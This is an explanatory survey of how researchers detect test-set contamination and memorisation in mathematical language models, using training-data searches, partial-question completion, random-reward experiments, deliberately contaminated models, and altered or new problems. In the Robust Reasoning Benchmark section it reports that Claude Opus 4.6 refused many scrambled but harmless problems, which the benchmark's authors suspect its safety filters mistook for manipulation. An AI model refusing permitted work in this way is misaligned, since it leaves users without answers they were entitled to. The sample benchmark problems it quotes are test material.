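Half of the pages contained the right answer, which suggests that the collection included answers to at least 3% of the test problems. Almost all of these answers were in solutions that differed from the official ones, and Minerva's BLEU test on outputs can't detect solutions of that kind.

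To see whether the hits had helped, they compared the 34-billion-parameter Llemma's accuracy on problems with and without one.

| MATH level | Problems with a hit | Accuracy with a hit | Accuracy without a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 72.7% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 28 | 35.7% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 56 | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 94 | 14.9% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 181 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

There is no consistent difference. Llemma solved 60 of the 370 problems with hits, the same number it would have solved at the rates in the last column. Chance could hide a gain of about 13 problems, which would add only 0.3 points to the score on the full test set. The comparison has to be made level by level because hits were most common among the hardest problems. With all levels combined, Llemma solved 16% of the problems with hits and 25% of the whole test set, which would make hits look harmful.

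### What a hit proves

A hit of this length is strong evidence that the training text contained a passage from the question or solution. It does not prove that the answer was there too, and in half of the pages that Azerbayev and colleagues read, the answer was missing or wrong. It also does not prove that the model can reproduce the passage, or that the model would have failed the question without it.

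The task in one MATH problem is to add up all integers k for which the triangle bounded by y = (2/3)x + 5, the x-axis and x = k has an area below 20. A forum page in OpenWebMath contained the problem and a full solution with the correct answer, −120. The 7-billion-parameter Llemma, which was trained on this collection, still answered 10. It took the triangle's base to be k, but the base runs from −7.5, where the sloping line crosses the x-axis, to k.

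Nwadike and colleagues write that when test questions are in the training data, a reasoning test becomes a test of memorisation, which they define as near-exact retrieval of a previously seen sequence. Llemma's results show that this need not happen. Its larger model was trained on the web pages only about twice, and a model may need many more repetitions to retain a page. The larger model's solutions also shared a 30-token run with OpenWebMath in only 14 cases, which were common number sequences, such as the Fibonacci numbers, and one factored polynomial.

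Azerbayev and colleagues call their 7% figure a lower bound because such searches miss reworded questions. They also did not search the arXiv papers in their own collection, and they could not search the pretraining data of Llama 2, which Llemma is derived from, because Meta has not released it.

### Why the two searches disagreed

If 7% of all test problems had been in Minerva's web pages, the chance of finding none among 100 problems picked at random would be below 0.1%. But the 100 problems checked were ones Minerva answered most confidently, and these were probably easier. Almost half of the Llemma hits were on level 5 problems, and only 11 were on level 1.

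The methods also differ. The Minerva team scored the web text against problems together with their official answers. A page with the question but not the official solution might therefore fall below the 250 best scores, whereas an n-gram search flags it on the question alone. Almost none of the pages that Azerbayev and colleagues read had the official solution.

Finally, the two models' training data differed. Minerva's web pages were collected up to January 2022 and Llemma's text up to April 2023, so people had another 15 months to post MATH problems online. Google also dropped pages whose formulas it could not recover. This may have removed some of the forums that OpenWebMath includes, but people outside Google cannot check without its data.

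### Completing a question from its first words

When the training text is secret, researchers can give a model part of a test question and check whether it can complete the rest, a method called partial-prompt completion. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 40%, 60% or 80% of benchmark questions and let them continue by greedy decoding. They counted how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly and how often it included the right answer.

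One problem in the MATH benchmark is to count the whole numbers n greater than 1 for which 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, given only the text up to "n > 1 is", completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters continued the same text with a different question, about divisors, and answered that instead.

The table shows results when the models received the first 60% of each question. Its last column gives Qwen's score on complete questions for comparison.

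| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest reproduced exactly | Llama3.1-8B: rest reproduced exactly | Qwen: right answer from 60% | Qwen: right answer from whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC contests | 83 | 42.2% | 0% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| MinervaMath (OCWCourses) | 272 | 0.37% | 0% | 2.9% | 14.7% |
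| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the last 40% of half the questions in MATH-500 word for word. It could not have done this by guessing, so its training text almost certainly included those questions, probably many times. The rate fell to zero on AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, both released after the model. On MinervaMath the rate was 0.37%, which is a single problem. This suggests that the benchmark's text was not widely copied, but Qwen may still have trained on the original MIT problems. The contractors who prepared the set had reworded many of them, and a test for exact wording would miss those.

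The right-answer columns are harder to interpret. The Llama base model found the right answer to 2.4% of MATH-500 from partial questions but only 1.6% from complete ones, because it had no solved examples to follow. Llama's instruction-trained version is a better baseline. It scored 43.6% on complete questions and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of each question. A model can therefore sometimes get the answer without the end of the question, but Llama's 15.0% is far below Qwen's 53.6%.

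These figures don't show how much of Qwen's 72.2% depends on memorisation, since a model may be able to solve a question it can also recite. The AIME results give conflicting evidence. With greedy decoding, Qwen solved four of the 30 problems from 2024, some of which it could recite, and five from 2025, which it could not have seen. Its average score over 16 samples per problem was 18.3% on the 2024 exam and 6.9% on the 2025 one. The drop in average score is consistent with memorisation, but the 2025 exam may also have been harder.

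Recitation also becomes harder to detect after chat training. Wu and colleagues found that, given the start of a MATH-500 question, base versions of the newer Qwen3 reproduced the rest for 21.8% of questions at 4 billion parameters, 32.0% at 8 billion and 43.6% at 14 billion. The chat versions, which were trained from these base models, did so for only 5% to 7%. A low completion rate from a chat model is therefore poor evidence that its training text did not contain the test questions.

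### Random rewards and RandomCalculation

These findings may help explain a puzzling result from 2025. Several researchers found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers, while Llama models gained little or got worse. If a model has memorised the answers, training might make it more likely to produce them.

Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that part of it came from formatting. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with each question in the standard chat format and 72.2% without that format. Training raised the score in the chat format to about the level the model had already reached without the format. Learning the format requires neither learning mathematics nor memorising answers.

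To test models on problems that could not have leaked, they wrote a program called RandomCalculation. It builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from the numbers 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One five-step problem has the answer 8586.00036544592. A model almost never gets every decimal place right, so an all-or-nothing reward would be zero nearly every time. They used partial credit instead, where a is the model's answer, b the correct one and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero:

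r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

For that problem, an answer of 8586 earns almost 1. An answer of 8600 earns about 0.5, because it is more than one unit off but very close in relative terms.

On problems with 5 or 10 steps, Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, it improved slightly and erratically on 5-step problems, and the gain faded on 10-step ones. When correct answers earned lower rewards than wrong ones, its performance collapsed. The researchers concluded that random rewards raise Qwen's MATH-500 score because it memorised test questions, not because it has strong mathematical ability.

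Their explanation depends on how GRPO, the training method described in the previous section, limits changes in a token's probability. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down. Suppose the limit is 20%. Once the probability has moved more than 20% from its old value, GRPO blocks pushes further away but allows pushes back, so the probability stays near where it began. For a token with probability 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6. For one with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has any effect and the token becomes more likely on balance. Random rewards therefore strengthen the model's existing strong preferences, and on MATH-500 Qwen strongly prefers the right answers.

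The inference from strong preference to memorisation is weak because a model also assigns high probabilities to steps it can work out easily, and many MATH-500 problems are easier for it than a 10-step calculation with long decimals. RandomCalculation is new, but it also differs from MATH-500 in difficulty, type of problem and reward. A fairer test would use new competition problems of similar difficulty. The completion results are stronger evidence than the random-reward results that MATH-500 leaked.

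Later papers have taken both sides. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to a change in entropy, or how widely a model's choices are spread. Narrowing those choices helps whenever the model's most likely answer is right, whether memorised or worked out, so this explanation is compatible with that of Wu and colleagues. The paper also notes that Alibaba acknowledged possible contamination in its report on Qwen2.5-Math, because the training and validation problems in MATH are so similar.

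*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) extended the experiment to Qwen3-8B, which gained from incorrect rewards across six benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 and the open model OLMo 2 did not. It treats Qwen3's gain as strong initial evidence of contamination. This reasoning is circular if contamination is also supposed to explain the gain, but the Qwen3 completion rates provide separate evidence. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random-reward training to probe what a model can already do. It draws the modest conclusion from the RandomCalculation results that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems.

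### Contamination scores for four small models

The CoDeC method measures a model's familiarity with a whole dataset by comparing how probable the model finds each test item on its own and after a few other items from the same dataset. These examples normally make an item easier to predict. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that they help less when the model already knows the dataset's style, and that they can disrupt its recall of memorised text. The contamination score is the percentage of items that are less probable with the examples.

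Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) scored four small models in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*. They used the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose training text predates both benchmarks, as a reference.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B (reference) | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 51.2% | 34.9% |
| Falcon3-3B-Instruct | 70.8% | 78.1% |

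Llama 3.2 scored higher than Qwen3 on both benchmarks, which is surprising because Llama 3.1, a different model, could complete hardly any MATH questions. To complete a test question, a model must reproduce its exact wording, while CoDeC also responds to familiarity with a dataset's style and structure. Task contamination from the public training problems can therefore raise a model's CoDeC score.

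Senatorov and colleagues made their own training and test splits from 9,951 MATH problems and 7,043 GSM8K problems. The official test sets have only 5,000 and 1,319 problems, so about half or more of their MATH problems and most of their GSM8K problems must come from the official training sets, which anyone may train on. If they computed the scores on these collections, a high score could reflect permitted training. The scores don't establish their conclusion that a model could solve much of MATH by recall. Llama 3.2's score of 51.2% does not mean that it memorised half the problems, and even Pythia scored 14.9% on MATH.

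### Contaminating models on purpose

Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, controlled what models had seen, whereas all of the methods above try to infer it. They fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, Pythia with 12 billion and Google's small Gemma 4 E2B on a mix of general instructions and 660 GSM8K training problems, and called the results the clean models. They then trained a copy of each clean model further, with five passes through a mix of general instructions and 660 GSM8K test questions with their solutions. They kept the other 659 test questions out of the training data.

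Each model generated 50 solutions to every test question. The clean Llama 2 averaged about 22% correct across the full test, and the contaminated copy averaged about 54%, although only half of the questions had leaked.

In a second version, another language model rewrote the 660 leaked questions, keeping the numbers and solutions, and the researchers tested the contaminated models on the original wording. An n-gram search would probably miss many of the rewritten questions, but leaking them still had a large effect. On a measure that averages the change in success rate question by question, the contaminated Llama 2 differed from the clean model by 0.25, compared with 0.33 when the leaked wording was exact. The difference was 0.22 compared with 0.31 for Gemma, and 0.19 compared with 0.21 for Pythia.

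The large effect here is compatible with the lack of one in Llemma because the models' exposure to test questions differed so much. The test questions made up about a quarter of the examples in a short final round of training, and the models were trained on each one five times. Llemma's larger model was trained on its leaked problems about twice each, scattered among 50 billion tokens. Neither case provides much evidence about large commercial models, whose training text may contain dozens of copies of a popular problem.

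The experiment also supports how Minerva's researchers chose which problems to search for. The contaminated Llama 2's samples stayed close to its greedy solution on leaked questions but varied widely on the others. Memorised problems produce consistent answers, although easy ones can too.

Hou and colleagues also tested methods that try to recover a clean score from a contaminated model by changing how it generates text. Measured question by question, LNE-blocking reduced Llama 2's gap only from 0.33 to 0.29. The difference in average score fell much further, from 0.32 to 0.02, because the method made the model too weak on some questions and left it too strong on others, and these errors cancelled out. Their own method, which lowers the probability of the next token whenever the model returns to its greedy solution, reduced the question-by-question gap to 0.19, the best result of those they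 tested. More than half of the distortion remained, so changing the questions or writing new ones, as was done for GSM1k, is more reliable than trying to correct the score.

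## Tests with altered problems

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can still test for memorisation by altering the test problems, for example by changing the numbers. A model that memorised the answers should then fail, while one that works the problems out should do about as well as before, provided the altered problems are no harder.

The alteration determines what a test can detect. In one school word problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and, on Sunday, double Friday's number, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The table lists four changes to this problem and compares the right answers with those of two imaginary models. The reciting model answers 190 whenever it recognises the problem. The recipe model always doubles Friday's number and adds up the three days.

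| Change | Altered problem | Right answer | Reciting model | Recipe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Priya picks plums instead | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 on Friday and 47 on Saturday | 140 | 190 | 140 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| New method | On Sunday, Oliver picks enough to double his total so far | 204 | 190 | 190 |

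A model that has memorised answers fails when the numbers change, but a model that has memorised solution steps fails only when the problem requires a new method. Changing the names catches the first model only if the unfamiliar wording stops it from recognising the problem. Adding an irrelevant clause catches neither, but it does catch a model that tries to use every number in a question. In the kiwi problem, such a model would subtract the five small kiwis and answer 185.

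Nwadike and colleagues similarly distinguish memorisation, which usually survives only small changes in wording, from "comprehension", or learned association, which also survives paraphrase. A model can therefore pass a rewording test without reasoning in their sense. A lower score on altered problems doesn't prove recitation either, because the altered problems may be harder or ambiguous, or the drop may be due to chance.

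### Minerva's twenty problems

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested the 62-billion-parameter Minerva on a small set of altered problems. They randomly picked twenty MATH problems that the model had solved by majority vote and modified each by hand, either rewording it slightly or changing its numbers and correcting the solution to match. They then compared the share of sampled solutions that were right before and after the change. Accuracy on the two versions was correlated, with no clear advantage for the originals, which they took as a sign of minimal memorisation.

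A test of twenty problems can reveal only a large effect. If Minerva had recited 5% of the problems it solved and would fail them once altered, a random sample of twenty solved problems would contain none of them 36% of the time. At 10%, the chance would still be 12%, and it drops below 5% only when the recited share exceeds about 14%. Minerva solved 43.4% of MATH by majority vote, so a 14% share would be about six points of its score. The test is good evidence that most of Minerva's score did not come from recitation, but it can't exclude a few points.

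A modest loss spread over all the problems would also be hard to detect. If the change in accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across problems, the average over twenty problems would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. However, the choice of problems slightly biased the test against Minerva. It had already solved the originals, some of them perhaps by luck, so its accuracy should have fallen a little on the altered versions even without memorisation.

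### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

Templates let researchers generate many more altered problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from the GSM8K test set and replaced their names and numbers with variables. They gave each variable a range of values and added conditions, for instance that the answer must be a whole number. They generated 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all, and tested 25 models on them with eight solved examples in the prompt and greedy decoding. Four of the models were OpenAI's, and the rest were open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

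Some altered problems are made harder by adding clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which changes the answer to $24. Adding a second clause, which takes 25% off any bill above $10, changes it to $18.

The table gives the results for seven of the models. The last column is for questions with new names, new numbers and an irrelevant clause.

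| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion, instruction-trained | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, instruction-trained | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
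| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in the questions, accuracy fell by four to eight points for the small Phi and Gemma models but did not fall for Llama 3 and GPT-4o. Changing only the names had little effect on accuracy, and changing only the numbers lowered it more.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that test questions might have leaked into the training data. They also hypothesised that current models were incapable of logical reasoning, which they defined as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal. In their view, models instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data, a process closer to "sophisticated pattern matching".

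Part of their evidence was that accuracy fell faster and varied more as they added clauses. Both effects have simpler explanations. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will get four steps right 81% of the time and eight steps right 66% of the time, whether or not it understands the problem. Scores on sets of 100 questions also vary most when accuracy is near 50%, so they spread out as accuracy falls towards that level. The accuracy of o1-preview hardly fell, and it scored 94.0% with two added clauses.

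### Chance and larger numbers

Each model's original score came from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% therefore has a standard error of 3.2 points, and its drop of 5.9 points on the altered questions is less than two standard errors. Testing the model on more altered questions would not reduce this standard error.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) tested the published scores for statistical significance in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR. Of the 25 models, three did significantly worse on the altered questions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 did not differ significantly. The researchers then tested for a general trend, using one model from each of seven groups so that closely related models did not count twice. A decline this consistent would occur by chance about 2% of the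 time when the test used the largest model in each group and 4% when it used the smallest, which is weak evidence of a real drop.

Two of the four significant results may come from errors in the published table. Gemma-7b and its instruction-trained version both have 25.6% on the altered questions, with the same spread, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-trained version likewise both have 74.6%, although they scored 61% and 74% on the originals. If someone copied the figures for one version into the row for the other, Gemma-7b's large drop and Llama3-8b's large gain are both artefacts.

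Mirzadeh and colleagues had used a different test, which treats the score on the original questions as an exact number. In a later version of their paper, they accepted that their results would not be significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues but rejected those assumptions. They argued that an ideal reasoner who has understood a question should get it right every time, so chance should play no part.

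This disagreement is partly about whether arithmetic is part of reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues count translating a story into operations as reasoning, but consider carrying out the operations mechanical. On this view, a model that sets up every problem correctly but sometimes adds wrongly would show some variation without failing to understand. Their view fits the data better, since even OpenAI's best models at the time did not score 100% on the original questions.

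Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the open models. They allowed for the fact that some questions are harder than others in every version:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × V + uᵢ

Here p is the probability that the model answers correctly, V is 1 for an altered question and 0 for an original, and uᵢ is higher for easier questions. The number b measures the effect of the alteration. To see how much b depends on the particular questions, they re-estimated it on 2,000 random resamples of the 100 templates. When they tested the 20 models separately, they found a significant effect for eight, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The other twelve may still have lost a few points, since 100 original questions are too few to rule that out.

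The altered questions also contained larger numbers than the originals. In the example template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed, the number of toys changed from 62 to between 100 and 500, and the number of bouncy balls from 14 to between 85 and 200. Ivanova and colleagues measured how often two models made mistakes in additions of different lengths, and used this to estimate the effect of the larger numbers in that one template. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance of getting all three calculations right fell from 86.6% to 82.1%, which is most of its 5.9-point drop on the benchmark. Llama 3's fell by less than a point.

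Długosz and colleagues checked all the templates and confirmed that the numbers in the altered questions were larger overall. They measured each question's arithmetic load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. For Oliver's 44 and 58 kiwis, this gives 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. When they added this measure to their formula, the effect of the alteration was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When the models wrote a Python program and left the arithmetic to the computer, larger numbers no longer made a significant difference.

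The effect of the altered questions also depended on the format of the prompt. The researchers rewrote the eight solved examples in four ways, two in words and two as Python code, and for five of the eight models the effect was no longer significant with any of the four. Only two models, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Mathstral, showed an effect for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from training data.

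Mirzadeh and colleagues, defending their test, published figures that support this account of Gemma 2. The equations in its solutions were correct 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% of the time on the altered questions. If a solution takes four calculations and errors in them are independent, this difference would lower the model's score by about two percentage points. Its score fell by 7.9 points, so arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop.

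### Irrelevant clauses

Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. Compared with questions that had only new names and numbers, accuracy fell by 63 points for Phi-3-mini, 32 points for GPT-4o and 15 points for o1-preview. Ivanova and colleagues found a statistically significant drop from the original questions for all 25 models.

On the question about Oliver's kiwis, Llama 3 and o1-mini both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that training data mostly contains word problems in which every number is needed, and that models therefore learn to turn each statement into an operation. The mistake is thus evidence of a learned habit but not of leaked test questions, since a model that had memorised the original solution and stuck to it would have ignored the small kiwis.

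Some of the added clauses are less clearly irrelevant than this one, so not every wrong answer is equally damning.

| Added clause | Expected answer | Answer given by | Is the clause ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average | 190 | o1-mini and Llama 3: 185 | No, because small kiwis are still kiwis |
| Prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation | $291 | o1-preview: $261.90 | Hardly, because the question gives current prices and asks what to pay now |
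| The buyers plan to donate 3 of 10 loaves and 2 of 10 muffins | $60 | o1-preview and o1-mini: $39 | Yes |

The donation question asks how much more the loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of them. A reader could reasonably take this condition to matter and compare the cost of what the buyers keep. The published examples don't show how many of the questions are ambiguous in this way. The ambiguity is unlikely to explain a drop of 63 points, but it could explain some of o1-preview's 15-point drop.

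Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried to help the models by changing the solved examples in the prompt. In one version, the examples were eight solved variants of the question the model was about to answer, without the irrelevant clause. In another, they were different questions that did contain irrelevant clauses, with solutions that ignored them. Neither change made much difference to most of the models they describe, though some weaker models improved a lot with the variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the results as a sign of a deeper flaw in the models' reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that the results are also hard to reconcile with the pattern-matching explanation, since a good pattern matcher should have copied the method from eight solved variants of the same question. They suggested telling the models that some information might not be relevant.

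Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the results of a school pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary as the models' did when only names changed. Ivanova and colleagues replied that people also make slips, such as copying a number incorrectly. Both claims are plausible, but neither group reported people's scores on the same questions, so the size of the models' drops can't be compared with people's.

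### Altered MATH problems

Some MATH problems have also become templates, which Srivastava and colleagues (2024) wrote by hand so that a program could vary the numbers and compute the new answers. The models in Srivastava and colleagues' study, of which GPT-4 was the best, scored 58% to 80% lower on the variants in relative terms, according to *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). A model that solved half of the original problems would have solved 10% to 21% of the variants.

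Huang and colleagues, from Princeton and Google, altered 279 MATH problems rated level 5, the hardest level. Twelve doctoral students wrote two new versions of each, editing the text as little as possible while making sure that the answer changed. The original method can solve the simple version but not the hard one.

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three are chosen at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sit next to each other. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people present in a set order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. The second presenter can be any of the ten people, and the two neighbours can present in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet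 treated the two conditions as equivalent and answered 1/12. The researchers repeated the question 20 times. The model was right half of the time, and 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

The researchers tested 18 models, without solved examples or access to a computer program. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
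| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, after reinforcement learning | 37.3% | 33.3% | 13.6% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

Across all 18 models, the simple changes lowered scores by an average of 2.5 points and the hard ones by 20. The simple changes had a smaller effect than those in the earlier template study, which Huang and colleagues took as a sign that newer models had become more robust. The two studies used different models and problems, so greater robustness is only one possible explanation.

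The simple changes exposed some memorisation. Of the 279 problems, 164 came from MATH's public training set and 115 from its test set, and most of the losses were on the training problems. MetaMath-13B, the clearest case, had evidently memorised many of the training problems. It solved 32.3% of them in their original form but only 7.3% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of the variants.

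In the partial-prompt tests described in the previous section, the base version of this Qwen model completed half of the MATH-500 questions word for word. The instruction-trained version scored 58.3% on original problems from the MATH test set and 53.9% on the simple variants. A drop of 4.4 points on 115 problems could be chance. Even if memorisation caused all of it, the model still solved more than half of the problems with new numbers.

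The large drop on the hard versions is not by itself evidence of memorisation, because Huang and colleagues asked their annotators for problems that need more advanced skills, and they say the hard set is more difficult. To separate difficulty from memorisation, they read 20 wrong answers from each of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude's (25%) to memorisation, mostly because the model applied a familiar technique where it no longer worked. The researchers made these judgements themselves.

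One of o1-mini's errors is hard to explain by difficulty. The original problem is to find all whole numbers that satisfy an equation. The hard version changes the equation and requires only the smallest solution. o1-mini solved the new equation but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of only 10. It made this mistake in five of 20 repeated attempts and made no other mistakes.

Showing the models the original problem and its solution before the altered one helped nearly all of them on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors but also led them to fail problems they had solved without it, and most models had a net gain of under five points.

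### Reasoning models in 2025 and 2026

These results suggest that models trained to reason at length before answering lose less accuracy on altered problems than earlier models did. Changing the numbers in GSM8K and MATH problems did not lower o1-mini's accuracy. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered o1-preview's accuracy by 15 points, about half of GPT-4o's loss. The hard changes to MATH problems lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 28 points and o1-mini's by 16, which still raised o1-mini's error rate from 6% to 22%. Tests published in 2026 have mostly altered problems in other ways.

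*REVERSEMATH* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) swaps the answer to a problem with one of the numbers in it. In a reversed version of the kiwi problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, some on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190, and the model must find Saturday's number, 58. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the reversed problems and then solved them, and the researchers kept only those where its answer matched the hidden number. They gave 20 open models ten attempts at each problem and averaged the results.

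| Model | MATH-500: original | MATH-500: reversed | AIME 2024: original | AIME 2024: reversed | AIME 2025: original | AIME 2025: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32 billion | 69.0% | 74.2% | 56.8% | 37.5% | 41.8% | 28.9% |
| Nemotron, 32 billion | 54.4% | 47.8% | 32.5% | 21.1% | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 62.2% | 64.5% | 40.0% | 31.8% | 32.1% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 79.0% | 75.5% | 25.0% | 26.8% | 16.4% | 43.6% |
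| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 50.4% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 23.2% |

The effect of reversing the problems varied. On MATH-500, 12 of the 20 models did better on the reversed problems and seven did worse. The first three models in the table, all reasoning models, lost 8 to 19 points on the 2024 AIME exam, as a model that had memorised the answers would. But they also lost 6 to 13 points on the 2025 exam. DeepSeek released its R1 models in January 2025, before that exam took place, so the R1 models can't have memorised its answers. Reversed AIME problems are probably harder for these models.

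For some weaker models, reversed AIME problems were much easier than the originals. Zhao and colleagues attributed this partly to low starting scores and the small number of problems. The method may also have contributed, because the number hidden in a competition problem is often small and easy to guess, and the check by Gemini 3 Flash removes reversed problems that it can't solve.

The models sometimes answered a reversed problem with the original problem's answer. They did so in 2.9% of responses on MATH-500, 1.1% on AIME 2024 and 0.4% on AIME 2025. Zhao and colleagues think the higher rates on older benchmarks suggest memorisation. However, a reversed problem includes the original answer among its given numbers, so a model could mistakenly copy it from the question without having seen the original problem.

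*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) alters the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. One reverses the letters of every word, so the kiwi problem would begin "revilO skcip 44 siwik". Others alternate the words or letters of two problems, or write the text along a zigzag path through a grid. The prompt explains the rule and tells the model to restore the problem before solving it.

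| Model | Average drop in accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking version | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

Claude's drop came mostly from refusals. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. The open models tried to solve the problems, but many failed to restore the original text, especially when the change broke words into separate letters. All the models handled changes to the vocabulary fairly well, such as an inserted "not not" or a list of words with swapped meanings.

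This benchmark is a weak test of memorisation. A model that follows the instructions first writes out the original AIME problem, and can then recall the answer if it has seen that problem before. The drops show how well models read unusual text, a skill that matters for reliability but is separate from solving the problem. Golikov and colleagues did not test people, although they describe the changes as trivial for a person with pen, paper and the rule.

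Another test put several unrelated problems, in their original wording, into a single prompt and scored only the last one. Every open model tested, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, was less accurate on that problem when it had to solve others first. The commercial models lost less accuracy. A model can therefore do worse on a familiar problem because of the text before it.

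## Tests with new problems

A model may do better on an altered problem because it saw the original in training. Problems written after the model's training data ends avoid this, because neither the question nor its solution can be in the training text for the model to recall. Using new problems also rules out reworded copies, which searches of the training text miss. It works even when developers keep that text secret, as long as they give the correct cutoff date.

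A new problem can still be of a familiar type, so a model may solve it just by applying a practised method to new numbers. New problems also take a lot of work to write, so the tests are often small and their scores imprecise. If a model does worse on a new test than on an old one, the new test may just be harder.

### Minerva on a Polish exam and on random sums

Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva on Poland's national mathematics exam of May 2022, which about 270,000 high-school students take every year. The newest web pages in Minerva's training data dated from January 2022, four months before the exam. The 62-billion-parameter model scored 57% and the 540-billion-parameter model 65%.

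The national average was also 57%, but that figure is from 2021, when different students took a different exam, so the comparison shows only that the smaller model scored roughly as well as a typical student. Lewkowycz and colleagues do not report the number of questions or how the answers were marked, so the sampling error is unknown.

One exam question asks for a proof that (a² + b²)/2 is greater than ((a + b)/2)² whenever a and b are different numbers. The largest Minerva multiplied out the square, cleared the fractions and moved everything to one side, which left (a − b)² > 0. It then wrote that the square of a real number is positive, which is true here because a and b differ. Because of the exam's date, Minerva can't have seen the answer key, but it could have recalled the argument, since this inequality is a standard exercise and older web pages almost certainly contain the same proof.

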